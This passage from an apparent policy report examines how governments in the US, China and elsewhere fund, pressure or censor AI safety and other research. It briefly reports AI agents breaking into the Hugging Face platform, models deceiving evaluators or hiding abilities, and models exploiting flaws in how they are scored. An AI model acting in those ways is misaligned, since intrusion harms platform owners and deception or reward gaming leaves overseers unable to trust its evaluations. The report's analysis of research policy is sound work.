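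Redaction is harder, because a redacted paper is of little use without a system for giving the rest to people who need it, as the flu dispute showed. In cryptography, outsiders can sometimes check a result without seeing the method. Matthew Green, a member of the review group, explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. A company that wanted to keep its method secret could let outsiders supply public keys. If it recovered the matching secret keys, they would know that the attack worked without learning how. This would not work for an attack that only weakens a cipher somewhat. Anthropic's two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that its attack on AES was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review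 Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, and an outsider could not have done so without the details.

The third method is to share sensitive material only with vetted people. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Vetting keeps out most criminals and still lets some outsiders look for faults. But whoever does the vetting can also keep out critics, and an American security agency would probably be slow to approve the foreign students who do much of the work in university laboratories.

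Chris Peikert, another member of the review group, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to use them. He also wants companies to report the attacks that failed. Defenders need to know which codes have survived a serious attempt, and these reports would usually help attackers less than a successful method would. The review group also asked companies to report what they tried, what resisted attack and how much effort they spent.

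Each method works better with a deadline. Newspapers could cover the fight over The Progressive as it happened, and the flu researchers knew that the board would look at their papers again. The joint statement of 5 December gives no date or triggering event for publishing the methods, such as the end of the move to new encryption. The companies could set either without revealing anything about the weaknesses, and could ask the review group to decide whether any extension is justified.

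## Political pressure on researchers and nonprofits

Officials and legislators can discourage research on a subject without classifying the work or banning anyone from doing it. They can cancel grants, open inquiries, refuse visas, publicly accuse researchers, or tell them which words to use.

### How pressure works without a ban

| Pressure | Cost to researchers | Evidence that would show an effect |
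|---|---|---|
| Cancelled grant | Salaries stop and experiments end halfway | Applications fall more on the targeted subject than on similar subjects |
| Legislative inquiry | Legal fees, staff time and exposure of private emails | Groups under inquiry drop more projects than comparable groups |
| Visa refusal | Lost jobs, conferences and collaborators | Foreign researchers leave the subject or the country |
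| Public accusation | Donors, partners and recruits may stay away | Donations or job applications fall after the accusation |
| Wording instruction | Rewriting, and work that is harder to find | The old words disappear, with or without the projects |

Even a small risk of losing funding can change which questions researchers choose. Suppose a professor has two ideas that she finds equally interesting, but one carries a 5% chance that officials will cancel the grant halfway. She picks the other idea. If 20 professors do the same, 20 projects never start, although officials would have cancelled only about one of them on average. The effect is weaker on researchers who care about only one question.

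Answering a legislative inquiry costs money even if the committee later drops the matter. If a nonprofit with an annual budget of $1 million pays lawyers $150,000 to answer a request for its emails, it has spent 15% of that budget. But legislators also have a duty to ask how agencies spend public money, and some of the inquiries described below raised fair questions.

### The NSF cancellations

On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it was cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities. *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025) reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, praised NSF for ending 402 "wasteful" diversity grants worth $233 million. The grants averaged about $580,000 each.

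NSF separately said that it would no longer prioritize research on misinformation, arguing that such research could infringe Americans' constitutional right to free speech.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on AI literacy that she had thought was the safest of her three NSF grants. The agency gave her no official reason, and she guessed that the cause was the word "misinformation" in the project's abstract. If she was right, officials were choosing which grants to cut based on their wording, and a researcher could lose funding over a word that had little to do with her research question.

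Some other evidence suggests that NSF chose which grants to cancel by their vocabulary. In October 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, published a report on 3,483 "questionable" NSF projects. Noam Ross, who was compiling a database of the cancelled grants, found many of them on Cruz's list. Democrats on the House science committee complained that Cruz's staff had mistaken scientific terms such as "biodiversity" for references to diversity policy. The overlap doesn't prove that NSF worked from the list, since NSF and Cruz's staff may have searched for the same words.

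NSF told researchers they could not appeal, although it normally lets scientists dispute funding decisions. The cancellations continued, and the journal Science (2025) later counted more than 1,700. Technical AI safety was not among the subjects NSF had singled out, but studies of biased models or AI-generated falsehoods were much closer to them.

### What the courts decided

Researchers at the University of California sued, and on 23 June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore cancelled grants across the university, according to *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, from the researchers' law firm, Farella Braun + Martel. The agencies had sent form letters that gave no specific reason for ending each grant. In July NSF suspended grants to the university's Los Angeles campus instead of terminating them. Lin ruled in *Thakur v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Northern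 District of California, 2025) that a long or indefinite suspension counts as a termination, and NSF restored the money at once, as Science reported. An appeals court upheld her original order in May 2026, and the Justice Department took the case to the Supreme Court.

Other researchers were less successful in court. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health go ahead with similar grant cancellations, according to Ars Technica's *Deeply divided Supreme Court lets NIH grant terminations continue* (2025). The majority thought disputes over grant money belonged in a court that hears contract claims against the government. E&E News' *Trump's NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants* reported that Judge Jia Cobb, in Washington, then refused to freeze the cancellation of about 1,600 NSF grants worth more than $1 billion. She also expected the constitutional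 claims to fail, according to Higher Ed Dive. Lin did not consider herself bound by the Supreme Court's decision. She reasoned that universities sign the grant agreements, so individual researchers cannot bring contract claims.

As a result, a researcher's protection depended on her employer. If professors at Berkeley and Boulder received the same form letter on the same day, only the Berkeley professor would get her grant back while the case continued.

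A July 2026 ruling could help more people. Times Higher Education's *Trump can't cite changed priorities to terminate grants* (2026) reports that the ruling limits the government's power to cancel grants over changed priorities. But the White House budget office has proposed a rule that may restore this power, and the Senate's November spending bills would not block the rule, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The administration also wants to abolish NSF's social science directorate, the natural place to apply for funding for something like the welfare study. The Senate's appropriations committee rejected that plan, and the House bill does not mention it.

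### Misinformation research as a precedent

The nearest precedent in technology policy is the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that Alex Stamos founded in 2019. During the 2020 election, the Observatory and three partners looked for false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. According to the four groups, the companies labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the reported links. The Observatory and the University of Washington later shared a $3 million NSF grant.

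Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, argued that the project had helped the government violate the First Amendment. Federal cybersecurity officials had been in contact with the researchers, and critics believed the officials were using a university to get lawful speech taken down. The critics also complained that the researchers had reported jokes, opinions and true statements, mostly from conservatives.

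Part of this criticism is fair. Researchers who ask a company to act on a post are doing more than studying it, and the person who wrote the post gets no hearing. But the companies ignored about two-thirds of the reports, which does not look like coercion. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a related case because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had the right to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms.

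Jordan's committee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and private groups sued the university. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the Observatory down after spending millions of dollars on legal costs. Stamos had already left, and the university did not renew the research director's contract. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre and said the Observatory's founding grants would soon run out.

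A shortage of money is therefore a competing explanation, though a centre facing large legal bills and a hostile committee will also find it harder to attract donors. The political pressure seems to have mattered, because the election work ended while research on child safety, which Jordan's committee had not attacked, continued. The University of Washington faced the same inquiry but kept its centre open, so the outcome also depended on the university.

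In December 2025 the State Department extended the pressure to foreigners by barring five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of trying to force American platforms to censor American opinions. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act. The others ran organisations that research or campaign against online hate and disinformation. The accusation makes most sense for Breton, because he had held public power over the companies, while the other four could only publish, complain and persuade. One of those four, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent resident of the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

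The same month, Reuters reported that the State Department had told its staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. A European researcher who uses the Digital Services Act to get data from an American platform now has to consider whether a critical paper could keep her from getting a job in California.

### Early questions about AI safety groups

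The first notable inquiry into AI safety research was mild and bipartisan. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House science committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. They worried that the institute might fund outside organisations without ensuring that their research was transparent, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). They also faulted the field for excessive self-citation and a lack of rigorous criticism, according to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*.

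*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports a committee spokeswoman's statement that NIST staff had spoken of giving research grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition. As an example of work that lacked academic peer review, the legislators cited a report on AI and biological weapons by RAND, a think tank that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. These concerns were reasonable, and an open competition would have helped independent researchers who knew nobody at NIST. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Representative Foushee's office, lists Jay Obernolte among the letter's signatories. He later wrote the bill to make the institute permanent, so the letter was hardly an attack on safety research itself.

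In a more threatening letter in November 2024, Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act by trying to influence American AI policy. The Act requires people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign organisation to register and disclose their activities and funding. Wilful violations can lead to five years in prison. Cruz named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that was helping AISI run a conference in San Francisco. It had also lobbied officials and submitted comments on AI policy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

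Cruz believed that Europeans were trying to hold back American AI. Voters have an interest in knowing when foreigners lobby their government, particularly if a foreign state is involved. But answering a public consultation and discussing safety tests at a conference are normal academic activities, and the Act exempts academic and scientific work that isn't political. A letter like this is effective because the exemption's boundary is vague, so a small foreign nonprofit may need a lawyer to find out whether it can safely comment. In February 2025 the next attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made prosecution of a research group less likely.

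WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members of the AI Safety Institute's research consortium a new agreement that replaced the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" with a request to reduce "ideological bias". The administration argued that earlier safety policy had brought political views into AI models. The change seems to have affected the vocabulary of technical research more than its substance, since AI Forge later covered many of the same topics, though not fairness.

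### Accusations in 2026

Most of the foreign-influence letters of 2026 concerned opposition to data centres. In June, Republican senator Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. Cotton said China was using the network to turn Americans against AI infrastructure. He also objected to a Senate event on AI's "existential threat", saying that two of its four speakers were Chinese government affiliates. One of them was a professor at Tsinghua University. This objection extended the same suspicion to ordinary exchanges between safety researchers.

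Six House Republicans followed in July with a letter from Representative Gooden's office (2026). They asked whether any group that lobbies on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent, but did not name an AI safety group. In September, two House committee chairmen asked the tax authorities to examine nonprofits that opposed data centres, according to *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). Donald Trump, however, told reporters that he was not worried about Chinese funding of the movement, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*.

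The accusers have some evidence. The House letter cites an OpenAI report on influence operations linked to China that targeted American debates about AI, and China would gain if the United States built fewer data centres. But a foreign government can promote an argument without help from the people who first made it. Investigators would need to show payments or instructions, because a shared opinion isn't evidence of either.

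AI safety itself became a target in September, after prominent figures in the industry called for slower development. Trump called fears of AI a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations that wanted tougher regulation. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of AI safety research. Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House in which an outside adviser accused the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

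The accusers act partly because they believe regulation would let China overtake the United States, and partly because they object to donors' influence on policy. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the independence of groups backed by such donors. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traced grants, former jobs and political donations linking campaigners to the effective altruism movement, and concluded that they had planned the push for a slowdown in advance.

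Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for NSF's own safety programme in 2023, and a field with a few large funders may neglect the risks that don't interest them. The usual remedy is disclosure, and much of the Stanford Review's evidence came from public records. That evidence shows that the people involved knew and funded one another, which is common in small fields, but it does little to establish whether their findings were wrong. An Economist editorial, carried by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, similarly complained that critics found it easier to attack the people than the argument, though it shared some of their unease about the movement's moral reasoning.

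The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also expected to examine METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as part of its investigation of AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. METR had helped write a 91-page report on how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed that incident, and the commission may simply want evidence that METR holds, but METR would have to pay a lawyer even as a friendly witness. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI received the first demands and that outside organisations would get theirs later.

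Tax status is another possible source of pressure. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) objected to reported Treasury plans to strip left-leaning nonprofits of their tax exemption. The groups named were not AI safety groups, but the threat would be serious for one. A donor who saves 35% in tax on a $100,000 gift pays $65,000 after tax, but would pay the full amount if the group lost its exemption. Federal law forbids senior executive officials to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer, but it does not apply to members of Congress, who can ask in public.

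The theory of tolerance described earlier predicts more pressure before elections and after accidents. September 2026 came shortly before the midterms and after the Hugging Face incident. But safety advocates had also become much more vocal that month, so their opponents may just have been responding to them.

### Evidence of self-censorship

The best measurements of how political pressure affects researchers come from medicine. In 2003 critics in Congress questioned a list of federal health grants, many of them for research on sex and drug use. The National Institutes of Health defended the grants and did not cancel them. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the scientists on the list. About half said they now left controversial words out of their grant applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. The figures are self-reported and cover only scientists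 the critics had singled out, so they can't be applied to scientists in general, but they do show that an inquiry can change research even when no grants are cancelled.

Text studies can cover many more people but are harder to interpret. NPR found that the phrase "climate change" appeared in far fewer NSF grant summaries in 2017, Trump's first year in office. Scientists told NPR that they were avoiding the phrase, so some of the research probably continued under other names.

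A similar study of the 2025 cancellations would have to allow for NSF's smaller number of awards. Suppose 200 of 10,000 awards mentioned misinformation before the cancellations and 40 of 6,000 did afterwards. The general slowdown alone would have reduced the 200 to 120, which leaves a drop of 80 unexplained. Some researchers may have chosen another word, some may have changed subject, and reviewers may have rejected the rest. Distinguishing these explanations would require all the applications, but NSF does not publish the failed ones.

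For AI safety, the evidence is still anecdotal, and it points both ways. An NSF programme director would speak to Miller and Zimmer only anonymously, for fear of retribution. Jedda Foreman, one of the researchers who sued, works on science education rather than AI. She told Science that she checked NSF's website every Friday, the day it usually announced cancellations. By contrast, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026) that the movement was growing again and saw the attention as a reason to open up. Attendance at the movement's October conference in New York supports his claim of growth, but it doesn't show how many people were frightened away.

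A better test would be an anonymous survey asking AI safety researchers which projects they have considered since 2024 and, if they dropped any, why. It should include researchers in Britain and Canada, who face less of this pressure, and people who have left the field.

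## Chinese state support for safety research and its limits

Chinese researchers publish a lot about how AI models deceive people, break down or help criminals. Nearly all of them work at universities, companies or state-backed laboratories. Under the official definition, a safe model must also give politically acceptable answers. A researcher can therefore have public money and considerable freedom to study one question and almost none to study another.

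### Who does the research

Most figures on Chinese AI safety research come from Concordia AI, a consultancy that The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes as a Beijing-based social enterprise. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models. The 2025 edition put the monthly average at 26, up from 11 a year earlier, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. Concordia's latest counts, reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), are about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Because these counts cover single months, a conference deadline could explain part of the rise, but the growth since 2024 is too large for timing to explain.

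Chinese AI safety research covers subjects that researchers in London or San Francisco would recognize, including making a model forget dangerous knowledge, detecting deception, and aligning systems more capable than people. Of the 28 groups that Concordia considers most important, 20 are at universities.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-authored about one paper in ten. According to *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay by Nick Corvino, the lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops its own InternLM models, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group on national AI safety standards. A safety researcher there who reported a serious fault in InternLM would be criticising an employer with a lot of influence over the field.

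In February 2025 several institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to AISI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad and saw few signs that it would test models itself. Its leaders claim to have the government's support, and the three researchers find this credible, but the association's exact relationship with the state is unclear. Its listed address is at Tsinghua, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

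Some of its members do test models. They check for problems ranging from helping someone make dangerous chemicals to giving answers that might harm China's national image. Singer and his colleagues sometimes found the quality of these tests hard to judge.

State bodies and consultancies also publicly criticize AI products. A major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the newsletter reported that the phrase passed a million views on one social network. In May, according to the newsletter, Concordia itself reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control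 had stagnated. Two months later it launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping attended, so the authorities evidently did not regard that kind of criticism as a threat.

### Who pays

Most budgets are not public. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the nearest equivalent of America's NSF, gives competitive grants to university scientists. There seems to be no published total for its spending on AI safety, for the safety programme at Shanghai AI Laboratory, or for the association's work across its member institutions. Outsiders can count the papers but cannot tell whether the state spent £10 million or £100 million on them.

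Corvino argues that independent safety groups in China have "basically no money". No dataset measures their funding, so he is relying on his knowledge of the field, but general figures on donations make his claim plausible. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) went to scientific research of all kinds. If 1% of that research money had gone to AI safety, the field would have received about $20 million, compared with the $250 million to $600 million a year that Corvino estimates Western donors give.

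The law also limits who can accept a gift. Since 2023, Article 4 of the Charity Law has required charitable work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. Foreign donors face a second law, in force since 2017. An American foundation that wants to fund a small safety group in Beijing must either register an office in China, under the supervision of the public security authorities, or find an approved Chinese partner, file the project as a temporary activity and send the money through the partner's bank account. Shawn Shieh, a researcher on civil society, found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80–90% of their funding from foreign sources before the 2017 law, and about the same share from domestic sources a few years later.

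This matters most for ideas that no official has heard of yet. A Chinese graduate with an odd question usually needs the backing of a professor or a state laboratory, while an American whom NSF turns down can try Coefficient Giving. Corvino points out that the early Western field formed around people who pursued such questions long before any government took an interest.

Companies do pay for one kind of safety work, which is help passing the government's test for AI products. Before launching an AI product to the Chinese public, a developer must get on an official list, which had more than 6,000 approved companies when ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* examined it. Vendors now sell help with the application. This creates safety jobs, but nobody is paying to find out whether the test is a good one.

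### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a policy on "AI *anquan*" can cover a robot that injures a worker, a stolen model and a chatbot that criticises the party. Translating it as "safety" may suggest a narrower subject than Chinese officials have in mind.

National standards published in 2025 combine these meanings. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), they require developers to guard against 31 risks and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Some of the risks match international practice, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One of the bodies behind the standards helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research as a possible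 form of "terrorism and extremism".

Western analysts disagree about how much this should affect their view of Chinese safety work. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared the concern about extreme risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge that another Carnegie researcher saw as a sign of surprising agreement with American developers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the standards, so they probably understood "safety" in the party's sense too.

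Both readings fit the evidence, because the two kinds of safety have different legal force. The content rules are compulsory. The official AI Safety Governance Framework warns of models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, but according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it imposes no duties based on what a model can do. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 models had results by launch day. The companies may have tested many more in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

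A safety team at a Chinese company therefore has a deadline for its work on political content, while its other safety work is mostly just encouraged. If the team has ten people and an inspection next month, most of them will probably work on the 2,000 questions. Some of that work is useful for other risks, since filters for forbidden political content and for bomb-making requests use much the same methods, but very little of it helps with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

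American officials have also brought politics into AI safety, for example when NIST asked its research partners to reduce "ideological bias". But American developers do not have to pass a test of a chatbot's political answers before releasing it to the public.

### What Chinese censors delete

The best-known evidence on tolerance in China comes from social media. For their 2013 paper, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts built a system that copied posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from the first half of 2011. Censors had removed roughly 13% of them.

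The three political scientists sorted sudden bursts of discussion by the event behind each one. When the event involved a crowd, or might produce one, censors deleted a large share of the posts, including those that supported the government. Otherwise, even harsh criticism of leaders and policies mostly survived. One heavily censored burst followed the Fukushima nuclear accident, when a hardly political rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation sent crowds rushing to the shops. Censors also removed pornography and criticism of the censors wherever they found them.

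Critical posts and posts about protests might have differed in some way the researchers had missed, so in 2014 they published an experiment. They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, choosing at random whether each post supported or attacked the government and whether it concerned an event that could bring people together. Posts about such events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be missing later, while criticism of the government made little difference. The result fits Lorentzen's model, in which a ruler wants to hear about bad officials but fears a revolt.

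Other researchers have since narrowed the finding. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the criticism that censors left up concerned policies on which the government had invited comments, and that censors were less tolerant of unsolicited criticism. Yun Tai and King-wa Fu compared deleted and surviving WeChat articles and in 2020 linked deletion to specific detail and descriptions of conflict. The original data are also old. In September 2013, during a campaign against influential bloggers, China's top court ruled that a defamatory post could lead to prison if 500 people shared it or it got 5,000 views.

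It is risky to apply these studies of deletion to scientists. A professor signs her papers, works for a state university and needs its permission to travel, so officials can punish her without deleting anything. The studies also miss papers that researchers decided not to write. They do suggest that a technical paper about deceptive models should be fairly safe, because it is unlikely to cause protests. A study of how Chinese chatbots suppress facts would be riskier, since it comes close to criticism of the censors.

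### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide, with warnings similar to those of American AI safety campaigners. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI rapidly improving itself, systems might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival.

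*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for AI development to slow down.

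The essay departs less from earlier policy than it first appears to. In September Chinese state media had attacked American proposals for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* found that Chinese regulators already considered loss of control serious enough to plan for. State media objected mainly to Americans setting the pace. However, the think tank that tested coding models had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

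The subject has probably become safer for researchers to raise, which is likely the main effect on them. A professor who worries about loss of control can now quote a party journal in a grant proposal, and the official who approves the grant can cite the same passage if anyone objects. This is a guess about incentives, and it is too early to confirm it from grant decisions.

The essay also suggests which projects officials are likely to want. An extract on Qiushi's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for faster research on trustworthy AI, identifying risks, tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, and for open-source sharing of the results. All of these would help a government control AI, but the list includes nothing that would help the public check how a government uses it.

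### Research on the state's own AI

Chinese experts write about the dangers of military AI, but usually without mentioning Chinese weapons. Qing Yuan warns that autonomous weapons are spreading, that AI shortens the time commanders have to decide, and that an algorithmic error could escalate a conflict, but names no country's forces. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Chinese state bodies, companies and foreign universities, acknowledges that military AI matters for safety but does not cover it. This omission is weak evidence of censorship, since the EU's AI Act also excludes military systems.

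Chinese defence specialists can be franker. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found that defence experts openly discussed technical problems that could hold back their armed forces. But they were writing about how to make military AI work. DARPA's AI Forge has much the same limit, though an American who wants to argue against a weapon can publish elsewhere with little risk of prison.

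Criticism of surveillance is a harder test of official tolerance, and one of the best-documented cases involves a lawyer, not an AI researcher. In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, publicly opposed a plan to use facial recognition on the Beijing subway. She kept her job and continued to write about the technology. Since June 2025, national rules have barred organisations from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would do. But when Lao criticised a proposed national internet ID in 2024, her post disappeared from the social network Weibo, which suspended her account. One professor's experience cannot establish a rule, but it fits the idea that officials tolerate complaints about a technology for longer than complaints about a flagship state programme.

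No well-known published study by a Chinese AI safety group measures how often a police system identifies the wrong person. Outsiders cannot tell whether researchers never tried, could not get the data, or finished a study and did not publish it. The anonymous survey suggested earlier for American researchers would be much harder to run in China, where respondents have more to fear from a leak.

In Britain, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, two University of Essex academics on a project with public research council money, observed the London police's trials of live facial recognition. They reported in 2019 that only 8 of 42 matches were verifiably correct. The police had given them access and disliked the report, but could not stop it. This result was better than the simple condition for tolerance would lead one to expect, and it depended on a funder outside the police and a university willing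 to publish.

Chinese rules also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public, as Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. American federal law has no general duty of public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents anyway. The Chinese developer Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later took it down and said that future findings would appear in state databases. Chinese companies can still be candid about technical faults. In June, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper concluding that models will inevitably learn to exploit flaws in how developers score them. That paper described a problem every developer has, which is easier to publish than an account of a particular accident.

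### Joint research with Americans

American rules make it harder for outsiders to work with the Chinese groups that know most about these problems. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added BAAI, one of the association's members, to its Entity List, so Americans need a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by export law. Published research is exempt. An American professor could write a paper with a BAAI scientist about an open-weight model, but her university's lawyers would want to review any unpublished code she sent to Beijing, and she might choose a co-author in another country instead. Working with Chinese researchers also carries political risk, as when Senator Cotton objected to a Tsinghua professor speaking at a Senate event on AI.

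Qing Yuan complains that export controls and exclusive clubs of countries have damaged trust so much that joint risk assessment is now difficult. The complaint is partly fair, but China's restrictions on foreign nonprofits also block joint projects, and the US government has reasons to worry about where American technology ends up. The two governments have started to talk again, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). After meeting Xi in November, Donald Trump said they would set up "some joint guardrails".

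Chinese and American scientists will need more than an incident channel between their governments to compare data. The simplest help would be a written statement from the US Commerce Department that unpublished safety tests of open-weight models need no licence, even when one of the researchers works at BAAI. China could make a similar exception to its rules on foreign funding, so that a foundation could pay for both halves of an experiment.

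## What other fields show about state-funded criticism

AI safety research is too young to show how often governments suppress or punish the criticism they fund. Policy evaluation, public health and nuclear safety are older fields, and in some of them researchers have surveyed their colleagues about pressure from officials.

### What researchers under contract report

In Britain, staff and students on a London School of Economics course emailed 357 academics to ask about the most recent evaluation each had done for a government body (LSE GV314 Group, 2014, *Evaluation under contract*). Of these, 204 (57%) replied.

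Departments had asked roughly half of the researchers to make substantial changes to a draft, meaning changes that affected how readers would interpret or weigh the findings. One researcher described an official who demanded an extra set of figures, believing they would flatter the programme, and then wanted them deleted because they didn't. The official's team called or emailed four or five times a day, and the figures were eventually removed from the executive summary.

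Most of these requests seem to have made little difference to the overall verdict. Of the 89 academics asked for changes, about three-quarters compromised, a fifth made the changes, and a handful refused. Those who compromised wrote supportive reports 52% of the time, against 46% for academics who were not asked for any, a gap small enough to be chance. Many said they had accepted changes of wording but not changes that contradicted the data.

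Control over the research questions mattered much more. The share of reports that supported the policy was 23% when the academics set the questions themselves, 50% when the government set them, and 57% when the two worked together. An official can get a favourable report without asking anybody to lie. In the welfare study described earlier, a ministry could ask whether its staff find the fraud-detection model easy to use, and not ask whether it wrongly stops people's benefits.

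Another possible explanation is that departments write detailed questions for programmes they already have reason to think are working. The survey could not rule this out because the group had promised anonymity and did not ask what each project was about. Still, the result is a reason to worry more about AI Forge's list of challenges, which companies and agencies wrote, than about occasional requests to soften a paragraph.

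Australian academics gave a bleaker account. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008) summarises a survey that Holman and Yazahmeidi published in 2007. Of the public health academics they approached, 302 (46%) responded, from 17 universities. Sixty-four respondents (21%) said that a government had suppressed their own work in the previous five and a half years. Agencies most often sanitised the results, delayed them or blocked publication. In 48% of cases, the researchers believed that the agency had acted because the work drew attention to failings in health services. They reported that the agency succeeded in 87% of cases.

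Most of the British academics thought they had held firm, while most of the Australians thought they had lost. This is probably partly because the British figures include every substantial change a department asked for, even reasonable ones, while the Australian figures include only incidents that a researcher already regarded as suppression. The Australian agencies also had more leverage, since many owned the health data and offered contracts that let them veto publication.

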